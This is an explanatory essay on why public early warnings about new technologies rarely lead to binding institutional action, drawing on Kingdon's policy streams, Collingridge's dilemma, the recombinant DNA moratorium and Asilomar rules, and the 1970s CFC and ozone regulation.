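# Why prominent early warnings about emerging technologies rarely produce institutional action

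## What counts as an early warning, and what counts as action

Scientists and writers have often warned publicly that a new technology could do great harm, and a common complaint is that institutions rarely act on these warnings. In July 1974, eleven biologists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Within two years, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of that research, had made safety rules a condition of its grants. In *Wired* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy called on humanity to give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. His article started a long public argument, with rebuttals such as Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000), but it led to no rules.

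An early warning, as the term is used here, is a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, made before anyone has observed that harm. A doctor who reports that factory workers are falling ill is doing something valuable, but the report isn't an early warning because the harm has already appeared. The biologists' 1974 statement was an early warning, since they wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

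A request is a specific thing that a warner asks a named body to do. The biologists made one when they asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee. Joy wanted everybody, rather than a named body, to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge. As a rough test, an outsider should be able to check a year later whether the body did what was asked.

A lever is a power that an institution already holds and can use on the problem, such as a funder's right to set conditions on grants. A new world agency may well be needed, but it isn't a lever until governments create it. A warner may also make a precise request to an institution with no power over the matter, or never think of asking the one that has it.

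Institutional action is a lasting change in what organisations are required or set up to do. Debate, press coverage and a single hearing do not count.

### The outcome scale

Responses to a warning can be ranked on a five-step scale. Suppose several companies are breeding a fungus that digests waste plastic, and a group of mycologists warns that it could escape and attack plastic still in use, such as water pipes and cable insulation. This example and everything in the right-hand column are invented.

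| Step | Outcome | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion only | Newspapers interview the mycologists and a parliamentary committee holds one hearing |
| 2 | Official inquiry or funded research | The science ministry pays for a three-year study of whether spores survive outdoors |
| 3 | Voluntary pledge or norm | The companies promise to grow the fungus only in sealed tanks |
| 4 | Standing body or enforceable condition | The ministry refuses grants to any laboratory without sealed tanks |
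| 5 | Binding law or treaty | Parliament makes open-air release a crime |

Steps four and five meet the definition of institutional action. Steps two and three fall short because a study ends when its funding runs out and a company can drop a pledge as soon as it becomes inconvenient, though either may develop into something firmer.

The scale ranks outcomes only by how firmly they bind people. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of work, belongs at step three when it rests on consent alone. Yet scientists universally observed the voluntary moratorium of 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A statute that nobody enforces would rank two steps higher but might change nothing. A government can also pass a strict law about a related danger without addressing the one in the warning,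 so a high score requires checking what the rule covers.

### Truth, effect and counterfactual effect

An official response to a warning does not prove whether the warning was sound. Whether a warning is true depends on the technology, while its effect depends on what people do after hearing it. Officials can ignore a true warning or spend a great deal on a false alarm, which is a warning whose predicted harm would not have occurred even without precautions.

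The two questions are hard to keep apart because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. If parliament bans release of the fungus and the water pipes stay whole, the ban may have saved them, or the fungus may never have been able to live outdoors. In a real case from particle physics, while new accelerators were under construction at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, a few experts thought it worth assessing whether collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought the idea absurd. Specialists studied the risk, the research went ahead and nothing happened. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open two readings, both consistent with that outcome: the assessment was responsible management, or knowledge was so poor that the assessment was closer to a ritual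 and humanity simply got lucky.

Specialists also disagree on how to count false alarms. A review of 88 cases found only four false alarms, but Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the review used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real.

The effect that matters is the counterfactual one, the difference a warning made compared with what would have happened without it. Judging it means imagining a world without the warning but with everything else left in place, whereas judging whether the warning was true means imagining a world without the precautions. Action that followed a warning may have had other causes. The ministry may have drafted its sealed-tank rule a year before the mycologists wrote, a laboratory accident may have alarmed both the mycologists and the ministry, or a firm that sells sealed tanks may have persuaded the ministry. Minutes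 in which officials discuss the warning are better evidence of its effect than the order of events, and so is a rule that copies the wording of the request. A comparable country that had the technology but that the warning never reached, and where nothing was done, is better evidence still, but such cases are rare.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a warning too soon. Even if a warning has no visible effect within two years, it may have led someone to join the field who writes the relevant rule ten years later.

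### Kingdon: problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of why attention to a danger so often fails to turn into policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. He argued that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one are three separate "streams" that run side by side and can happen in any order, rather than successive steps that lead officials and their staff to the best option. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) sets out his account in detail.

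The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials could worry about many things but take only a fraction of them seriously. A dramatic event can shift their attention, but when the agenda is crowded, the shift tends to last only if the event confirms a worry people already had but weren't focused on. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when officials know that a solution exists.

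Solutions come from the policy stream, where researchers, congressional staff, budget officers and interest groups slowly circulate and revise ideas. A proposal has to look technically feasible, fit the values of specialists in the field, cost a tolerable amount and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Because attention shifts much faster than proposals develop, people often finish a proposal first and then wait for a suitable problem to attach it to.

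The politics stream covers what creates the motive and opportunity to act, such as the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and a change of government or of the party balance in Congress.

A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that policy can change. Most windows close before anyone uses them. The people who use them are policy entrepreneurs, whom Kingdon defined as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They may be politicians, lobbyists or academics, but all spend time and energy connecting a proposal to a problem at the right moment.

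In these terms, a warning adds to the problem stream, and also to the proposal stream if it comes with a request. The politics may be easier if a body can act under its present powers, because it does not have to wait for a new majority. The account also gives another reason for caution about crediting a warning with the action that follows it. If proposals usually come before the attention that carries them through, a rule adopted soon after a warning may well have been proposed before it.

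Later scholars have found gaps in Kingdon's model. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research on why issues reach the agenda and then go no further. Some of these scholars split Kingdon's window in two, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for the decision, where vetoes and party numbers count for more. Signé also reports Thomas Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not automatically open windows. Whether they do depends largely on whether the causes are clear and organised groups are ready to use the moment. The same caution applies to a warning shot, which is an event, rather than an argument, that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and to officials. How people describe a problem matters too. A study by Daniel Schiff that Signé cites found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of Congress when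 the discussion concerned economics but not when it concerned ethics.

The more serious complaint is that the framework is too flexible to be proved wrong. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which only 334 really applied it. They also quote an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. With hindsight, almost any reform looks like the opening of a policy window. The framework is useful only when someone can show, with dates, who held which proposal before the issue drew attention and what had changed in the politics.

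### Collingridge: early ignorance, late cost

Four years before Kingdon wrote about government in general, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma specific to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that society can easily control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he argued, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

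A technology's effects are hard to know early and hard to change later, and both problems have the same cause. The effects show only as firms deploy the technology and people arrange their lives around it, which gives those firms and people an interest in keeping it. An early warning, by definition, comes before this happens, when the technology can still take many forms. The warner is asking somebody to act while change is still easy, but has no observed harm to offer as a reason.

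The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI that is close to Collingridge's. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, but those that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge's dilemma does not include this second risk, so early control can do more harm than his version suggests.

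Some technologies have been controlled well, which would be impossible if Collingridge's dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that the dilemma is real but affects some technologies more than others. Control has gone fairly well where a new technology does harm by a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits exhaust, whose effects chemists already know. It has gone well in civil aviation and, the article argues, in nuclear power, because competent organisations run the systems and have built layers of precaution into equipment and routine. It has also gone well where the danger comes from scientific research itself. Knowledge is weakest here, but public funders can attach conditions to grants or stop the work, and the researchers form a small community that can argue the matter out. This last finding matters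 most for early warnings, because it shows that a danger can be controlled well even when it is poorly understood.

The difficult cases in the same article involve a newly discovered mechanism of harm, harms that depend heavily on how people choose to use a product, or a loose collection of techniques grouped under a single name, such as artificial intelligence or nanotechnology. Rules for such vaguely defined groups easily cover the wrong activities and miss the right ones.

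Collingridge's answers to his dilemma include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these answers. A request for such measures should need less proof, because officials can undo their mistakes.

### One example through both accounts

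In the fungus example, only four laboratories hold the fungus in year one, and a ban would cost a few salaries, but nobody can show that the spores survive outdoors. By year twelve, three hundred treatment plants use it, cities have signed long contracts, and engineers are finding holes in water mains. As Collingridge would expect, the proof of harm arrives when the contracts have already made a ban expensive.

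We cannot tell from his dilemma when, between those dates, a government will act. Suppose that the mycologists publish their warning in year three. Newspapers cover it for two weeks, but the mycologists have proposed no specific measure and the minister, who has just opened a treatment plant, does not act. In year six a spill ruins a hospital's pipes. An official in the environment ministry happens to have a draft licensing rule left over from an old dispute about live vaccines, and a new government wants to look decisive. Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics have now met, and the rule passes in four months.

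The mycologists may not have caused the rule, since the spill, the draft and the election would all have happened without them. But if the official understood what the damaged pipes meant only from having read the warning, then the warning made a difference three years after it seemed to have failed.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

The evidence comes from seven real cases: recombinant DNA, ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), nanotechnology, the early essays on machine intelligence, the warnings about AI since 2023, and mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules). They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, and because their outcomes differ widely. Each of these selection criteria biases the evidence somewhat.

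Choosing warnings by fame leaves out the forgotten ones, which are presumably the majority, and modest ones that a regulator dealt with within a month. The first omission makes action look more common than it is, the second makes it look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Requiring good documents favours cases from the United States. It also favours cases where agencies acted, because agencies produce minutes and rules when they act but few records when they ignore a warning.

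Choosing cases for their varied outcomes is the biggest obstacle to estimating how often warnings lead to action, because the share of successes then reflects the selection. Seven such cases can still suggest which features accompany action. Larger collections are also skewed. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes, a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. The cases of AI and mirror bacteria are still unfolding, so their places on the outcome scale are provisional.

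## Recombinant DNA: a warning that became a condition of funding

The biologists' letter of July 1974 followed three years of argument within their field, which began over SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His doctoral student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into bacteria. She would join the genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and grow the hybrid in *Escherichia coli*. This bacterium was the standard laboratory organism of molecular biology, and it also lives in the human gut.

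In June 1971 Mertz described the plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, feared that escaped bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes could settle in people's intestines, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that Mertz had already weighed the hazards against the benefits, partly because of a course at MIT that covered the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, though histories often present her only as the student whose experiment caused the trouble. Berg consulted colleagues, and that autumn he told his laboratory to postpone putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

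In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reconstructed what happened next from archives, tape recordings and interviews. He was not a neutral historian, because he had issued the eventual rules as NIH director. He reports that in January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to review the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no good evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist and one of the more worried people in the field, recalled feeling less concerned afterwards.

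The alarm might have faded if the technique had not suddenly become easy. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. In June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to splice together two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA.

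That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, within about half an hour, the remaining attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, to set up a committee with the Institute of Medicine. They also agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September as the Singer–Söll letter. The academy accepted, and Singer suggested Berg as chairman. In April 1974 he and six others met for one day at MIT and agreed on what became the July letter.

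American accounts usually start with the Gordon vote. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, another anniversary history, describes an evening at a 1971 summer school in Sicily when about eighty biologists discussed the same hazards with Berg until midnight. The worry had therefore been circulating for two years before anyone turned it into a request to a named body. The first official response came within weeks of that request.

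### The 1974 letter and the moratorium

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The paper asked only for careful thought about a broader class of work, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also called for an NIH advisory committee to oversee research into the hazards, develop ways of containing the molecules and write guidelines, and for an international meeting early in 1975.

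*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the signers kept the list of banned experiments short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. The reception was still mixed. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, misled because *Nature* had left out a word in printing, thought the Americans had banned his life's work and complained that they were pompous.

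Everyone nevertheless observed the moratorium, though they might not have. Lewis had earlier persuaded the NIH to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum promising precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke the promise. Unlike the memorandum, the moratorium had the academy's endorsement, the signatures of the leading people in a small field, and a conference only months away that might end it.

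### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists from 13 countries came back to Asilomar on 24 February 1975, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The NIH paid most of the cost. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by telling the participants that there was nobody else to turn to if they could not agree.

For two days agreement looked unlikely. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate scheme of classes and precautions, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about its "crystallizing into legislation". Anderson asked which members of the group had ever handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience with them. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions. Singer demanded to know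 what had changed in six months. A second working group, on animal viruses, thought existing rules for cancer laboratories were enough for most experiments. Only Lewis disagreed, asking for safer carriers of the DNA first. A day later the group had moved most of the way to his position.

The Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner helped to break the deadlock by championing "biological containment". Laboratories had always relied on physical containment, the equipment and habits that keep germs in. Brenner wanted researchers to also breed bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Work could then resume without proof that the hybrids were harmless. One group of specialists stayed up that night designing a weakened virus for the purpose.

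On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists what legal consequences they might face if somebody fell ill. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their experiments. By most accounts, this frightened the scientists into wanting an agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and put it to a vote in the morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Grace also reports a later claim, based on what Cohen and Boyer said, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some participants were afraid to vote as they believed. The vote may therefore overstate how much the scientists agreed.

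The next day the new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. This is unusually strong evidence that a warning had an effect. The signers had asked a named official for a committee, the official set one up, and its first act was to adopt a statement from the meeting their letter had called for. The NIH already had a biohazards committee, founded in 1972, but it dealt only with the agency's own laboratories. The letter also prompted action in Britain, where officials set up a working party to decide how British science should respond to it. The working party reported in January 1975.

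### How the rules worked

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle behind the rules, that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, mostly by where the DNA came from. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk. DNA from mammals and birds called for moderate-risk precautions and a weakened host, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Once researchers had isolated a piece of that DNA and shown what it did, they could handle it under lighter rules. Berg and colleagues wanted some experiments postponed, including copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make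 a harmful product.

The authors admitted that these ratings were guesses. They expected to revise them up or down, and wanted the precautions to be strictest at the start.

The NIH committee spent another year and a half on the details, according to Singer's 1976 account, and Fredrickson issued the finished Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They specified a physical and a biological containment level for each type of experiment. The National Library of Medicine describes these levels as follows:

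| Barrier | Level | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| Physical | P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| Physical | P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flows in rather than out |
| Physical | P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
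| Biological | EK1 | The usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| Biological | EK2 | K-12 altered so that on average one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| Biological | EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The two barriers supported each other, and neither was enough alone. A dense ten-litre culture holds about ten trillion bacteria. If somebody poured it down a sink and only one in 100 million survived, about 100,000 living cells would remain. A weakened host therefore helps most when good laboratory practice already keeps the number of escaping bacteria small.

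None of this was law, but the Guidelines applied from the day of their release to the NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors (NIH 1976). The agency paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, so a laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its funding. A committee of all the federal agencies that funded, performed or regulated such research later agreed to adopt the Guidelines and to require compliance from everyone they paid (Congressional Research Service 1982). This put the Guidelines at step four of the outcome scale, one above the moratorium.

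The funding condition did not bind companies that took no federal money. Grace found that they followed the Guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and good reasons of their own to comply. The condition also did not guarantee compliance among researchers who did take federal money. Yi points to a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

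### Cambridge, Congress and the laws that did not pass

The lawyers at Asilomar had predicted that the public would want a say, and it did. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted recombinant DNA research within the city. It then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. A local ban is blunter than the NIH's conditions, but it applies regardless of who funds the research.

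Members of Congress also drafted bills to control the work, but none became law. According to Grace, Berg's explanation was that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology could make money. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium and three months before Asilomar, and Boyer's company Genentech was founded in 1976. Yi adds that by the late 1970s scientists were complaining more about the effects of regulation and patents on their laboratories than about biological hazards.

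Meanwhile, the scientific case for a statute was weakening. Specialists meeting in Falmouth in 1977 concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. Congress could also leave the matter to the NIH, whose rules were already in force. Many of the scientists had hoped it would, because they could rewrite guidelines much more easily than a statute. Success at step four may therefore have made step five less likely. Britain still reached step five, and by 1990 it had given its Health and Safety Executive and environment ministry statutory authority over the technology.

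### Relaxation, and a replacement in draft

The NIH did not substantially loosen the rules until the end of 1978, more than a year after Falmouth. It then relaxed them repeatedly as experience accumulated, and Grace judged that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. In 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the advisory committee (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). In 2019 it ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials, arguing that other clinical research faced no such duplicate review.

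Yet the framework has also expanded to cover new dangers. NIH (2024) added containment requirements for gene drives, genetic modifications designed to spread through a wild population. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the minutes of the local biosafety committees that review experiments.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines entirely. It would cover natural germs that cause human disease, and toxins, as well as genetically modified organisms. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), the policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants, and it would let one or a few members of a local committee approve some low-risk work on behalf of the rest. NIH took comments until 19 October and planned to publish the final policy in the fall, but by early December it had not done so, and the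 existing Guidelines remained in force.

American officials still control risky biology largely by deciding what to fund. The draft policy would make compliance a condition of NIH funding, as in 1976. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research on biohazards, whoever paid for it. On 28 July 2026, the US government also banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category of experiments that can make germs more harmful.

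### Was the warning right?

Katja Grace studied the 1975 Asilomar conference to find out whether it offers any encouragement to people trying to prevent harm from advanced AI. She asked six questions about the conference, drawing on a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about which features made such efforts look unpromising to him. If the conference had shared those features and still succeeded, they would be weaker grounds for pessimism about the AI efforts.

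She first asked whether the danger was new. It was only partly new. Nobody had made these organisms before, but people had long experience of germs and of species introduced from other continents, and would have fought a new disease with the usual gloves and quarantines. She then asked whether eminent scientists were unconcerned, as many AI researchers seemed to be in 2015. The two cases differed sharply on this point, because the people who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were among the most distinguished in the field.

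She found the predictions in the two cases comparably complex. Biologists in 1975 relied on intuition, invented scenarios and general arguments about natural selection, and often lacked training in the relevant disciplines. Her fourth question was how specific the remedies were to the feared problem. They were fairly specific, since a moratorium is of little use if there is no danger, though better laboratory habits were worth having anyway. The biologists also couldn't count on much feedback, because nobody can recall an escaped organism.

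Her last question was whether anyone had acted at least fifteen years before the expected harm, and no one had. She described the risks that the conference addressed as "overwhelmingly immediate", since scientists had specific experiments waiting and the equipment to do them. Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers will accept burdensome restraint over a speculative danger, but it provides very little evidence about whether they will do so for a distant one.

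Grace concluded that the hazards "appear to have been close to non-existent". When a precaution succeeds, it is usually hard to tell whether it was needed. In this case, the NIH relaxed the precautions from 1978 onwards while the research grew enormously, and the accidental epidemics still did not come. Biologists also learned that DNA moves between species in nature far more often than they had supposed. On this evidence, the 1974 warning was largely a false alarm, but it still produced lasting rules.

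The warning may still have been sensible. Its signers had said plainly that they were guessing, and it can be worth guarding against an unlikely disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Fredrickson argued that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of harm or the benefits of the technology that followed, because the participants could have known neither.

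It is less clear that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also points out that halving the rate of escapes would help a lot if each escape caused a stomach ache. But if organisms escaped once a month and the first escape could destroy civilisation, halving the rate would delay that escape by only about a month. The scientists' judgement was also suspect. Several noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack said that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had threatened his own research.

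### Who set the agenda

Admirers of Asilomar stress that scientists halted their own promising work before anyone was hurt, and did so in front of the press. Berg believed this openness earned the public's trust. The meeting became a standard model for science policy, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up a set of principles.

Critics fault the organisers for excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the programme. The public had already been worrying about human engineering for years. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds the idea so widespread by 1973 that a medical magazine felt it had to reassure readers that no "Brave New World" was coming. One of the conference's working groups warned of military uses and recommended a treaty against them, but the published summary statement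 does not mention the subject.

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), complained that the participants had considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also suspected that the organisers had kept a working group's disagreement out of the main recommendations because a visible split might have led outsiders to take over. The historian Susan Wright extended the criticism to the following years in *Molecular Politics* (1994), a comparison of American and British policy. In her account, scientists and later companies kept the debate on laboratory hazards, where their own expertise counted most, and worked to prevent legislation.

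Some participants had said much the same at the time. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their field alone and asking for a longer moratorium until the public could take part. The attendees never formally discussed the letter.

Berg and Baltimore defended narrowing the agenda, arguing that a conference of experts can settle technical questions but not moral ones. They cited stem-cell research, where a later attempt to copy Asilomar failed because the dispute was about ethics. Their argument has some merit, since three and a half days were barely enough to agree on laboratory precautions, and a debate about eugenics would probably have left no time for them.

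But the defence explains only why those four days went as they did, not why nobody arranged a comparable process for the excluded questions, or why the people with the most to gain from the research should have decided which questions counted as technical. Krimsky and Wright's criticism is well founded on those points. They are less convincing if they mean that a wider agenda would have produced stronger rules. The NIH could refuse money to a careless laboratory, but it had no power over a foreign weapons programme, and a statement on weapons would have had to be addressed to someone else. Whether from prudence or self-interest, the organisers had limited the agenda to roughly what the NIH could control.

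## Ozone-destroying chemicals: thirteen years from prediction to treaty

In June 1974, a month before the biologists' letter, two chemists published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that most American households already had in their bathroom cabinets. Chemists first made CFCs in 1928 as a coolant for refrigerators. They are non-toxic, do not burn and cost little, so manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and plastic foam, to clean electronic parts and, above all, in spray cans.

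CFCs were not new by then, but the warning was still early because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The product's age makes this a harder test than recombinant DNA. Collingridge would have expected a billion-dollar business with customers in dozens of industries to be very difficult to control, and no single funder had the influence over CFCs that the NIH had over gene splicing.

### The chemistry behind the warning

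James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector of trace gases, found a CFC in every air sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica in 1971. The total in the atmosphere roughly matched all that factories had ever produced. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about this in 1972 and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. Rowland recalls in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006) that neither he nor Mario Molina, who joined his group in 1973, had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry.

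They first looked for anything that might remove CFCs near the ground. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine within about an hour. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, usually within months. Hydroxyl, a very reactive molecule in the air, attacks almost any compound in which carbon is bound to hydrogen. But CFCs are transparent, barely dissolve and contain no hydrogen, so they drift about for decades. Eventually they reach an altitude of around 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light that the ozone would have blocked lower down now hits them and knocks off a chlorine atom, which sets off two reactions:

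Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom takes that oxygen from the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Rowland estimates that this happens about 1,000 times before the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride. Hydroxyl can later release the chlorine, so one atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

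Part of this was already known. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), Senate testimony by the former chief US negotiator, credits Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone with proposing the chlorine chain in 1973, while they were studying rocket exhaust. They thought there was very little free chlorine in the stratosphere, but Molina and Rowland later found a large and growing supply.

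Molina and Rowland calculated that even if CFC emissions stayed at their 1972 level, the ozone layer would eventually lose 10 per cent or more of its ozone, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Because CFCs take so long to rise to the ozone layer, the damage would keep growing for some time after people had noticed it and stopped the emissions. Molina and Rowland recommended a worldwide ban on making and releasing CFCs.

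### Spray cans

Nobody had the power to impose a worldwide ban on CFCs, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission could ban spray cans that used them. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned the commission for an immediate ban (Environmental Law Reporter, *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). The commission refused in July 1975 for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute. It later granted the petition.

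Companies and their customers moved faster. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and other large firms followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) found that these decisions put at risk as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that releases from aerosols had fallen by about two-fifths before any federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

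In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the following month anyway. They needed no new agency. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the timetable, it explained that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated deodorants and hair sprays, EPA regulated pesticides, and the commission itself regulated household cleaners. The final rules came in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and could not ship old stock between states after 15 April 1979. Some medical inhalers and other essential sprays were exempt.

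The warning had therefore led to binding law, step five of the outcome scale, in under four years, at least for one use in one country. Federal Register (1993) records that the ban eliminated nearly half of all American CFC consumption. Sprays were the easiest use to give up. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and regulators regarded sprays as frivolous, according to a summary of Edward A. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993). Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

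Congress also prepared for the harder uses by amending the Clean Air Act in 1977. The amendment let EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger health, without having to prove that the damage was happening.

### The stall

DuPont had resisted from the start. In a June 1975 advertisement, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard. Two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its board chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace. DuPont and other producers spent $3 million to $5 million on academic research and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. They also warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025)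 lists ozone with tobacco, acid rain and climate change as disputes in which industry demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation.

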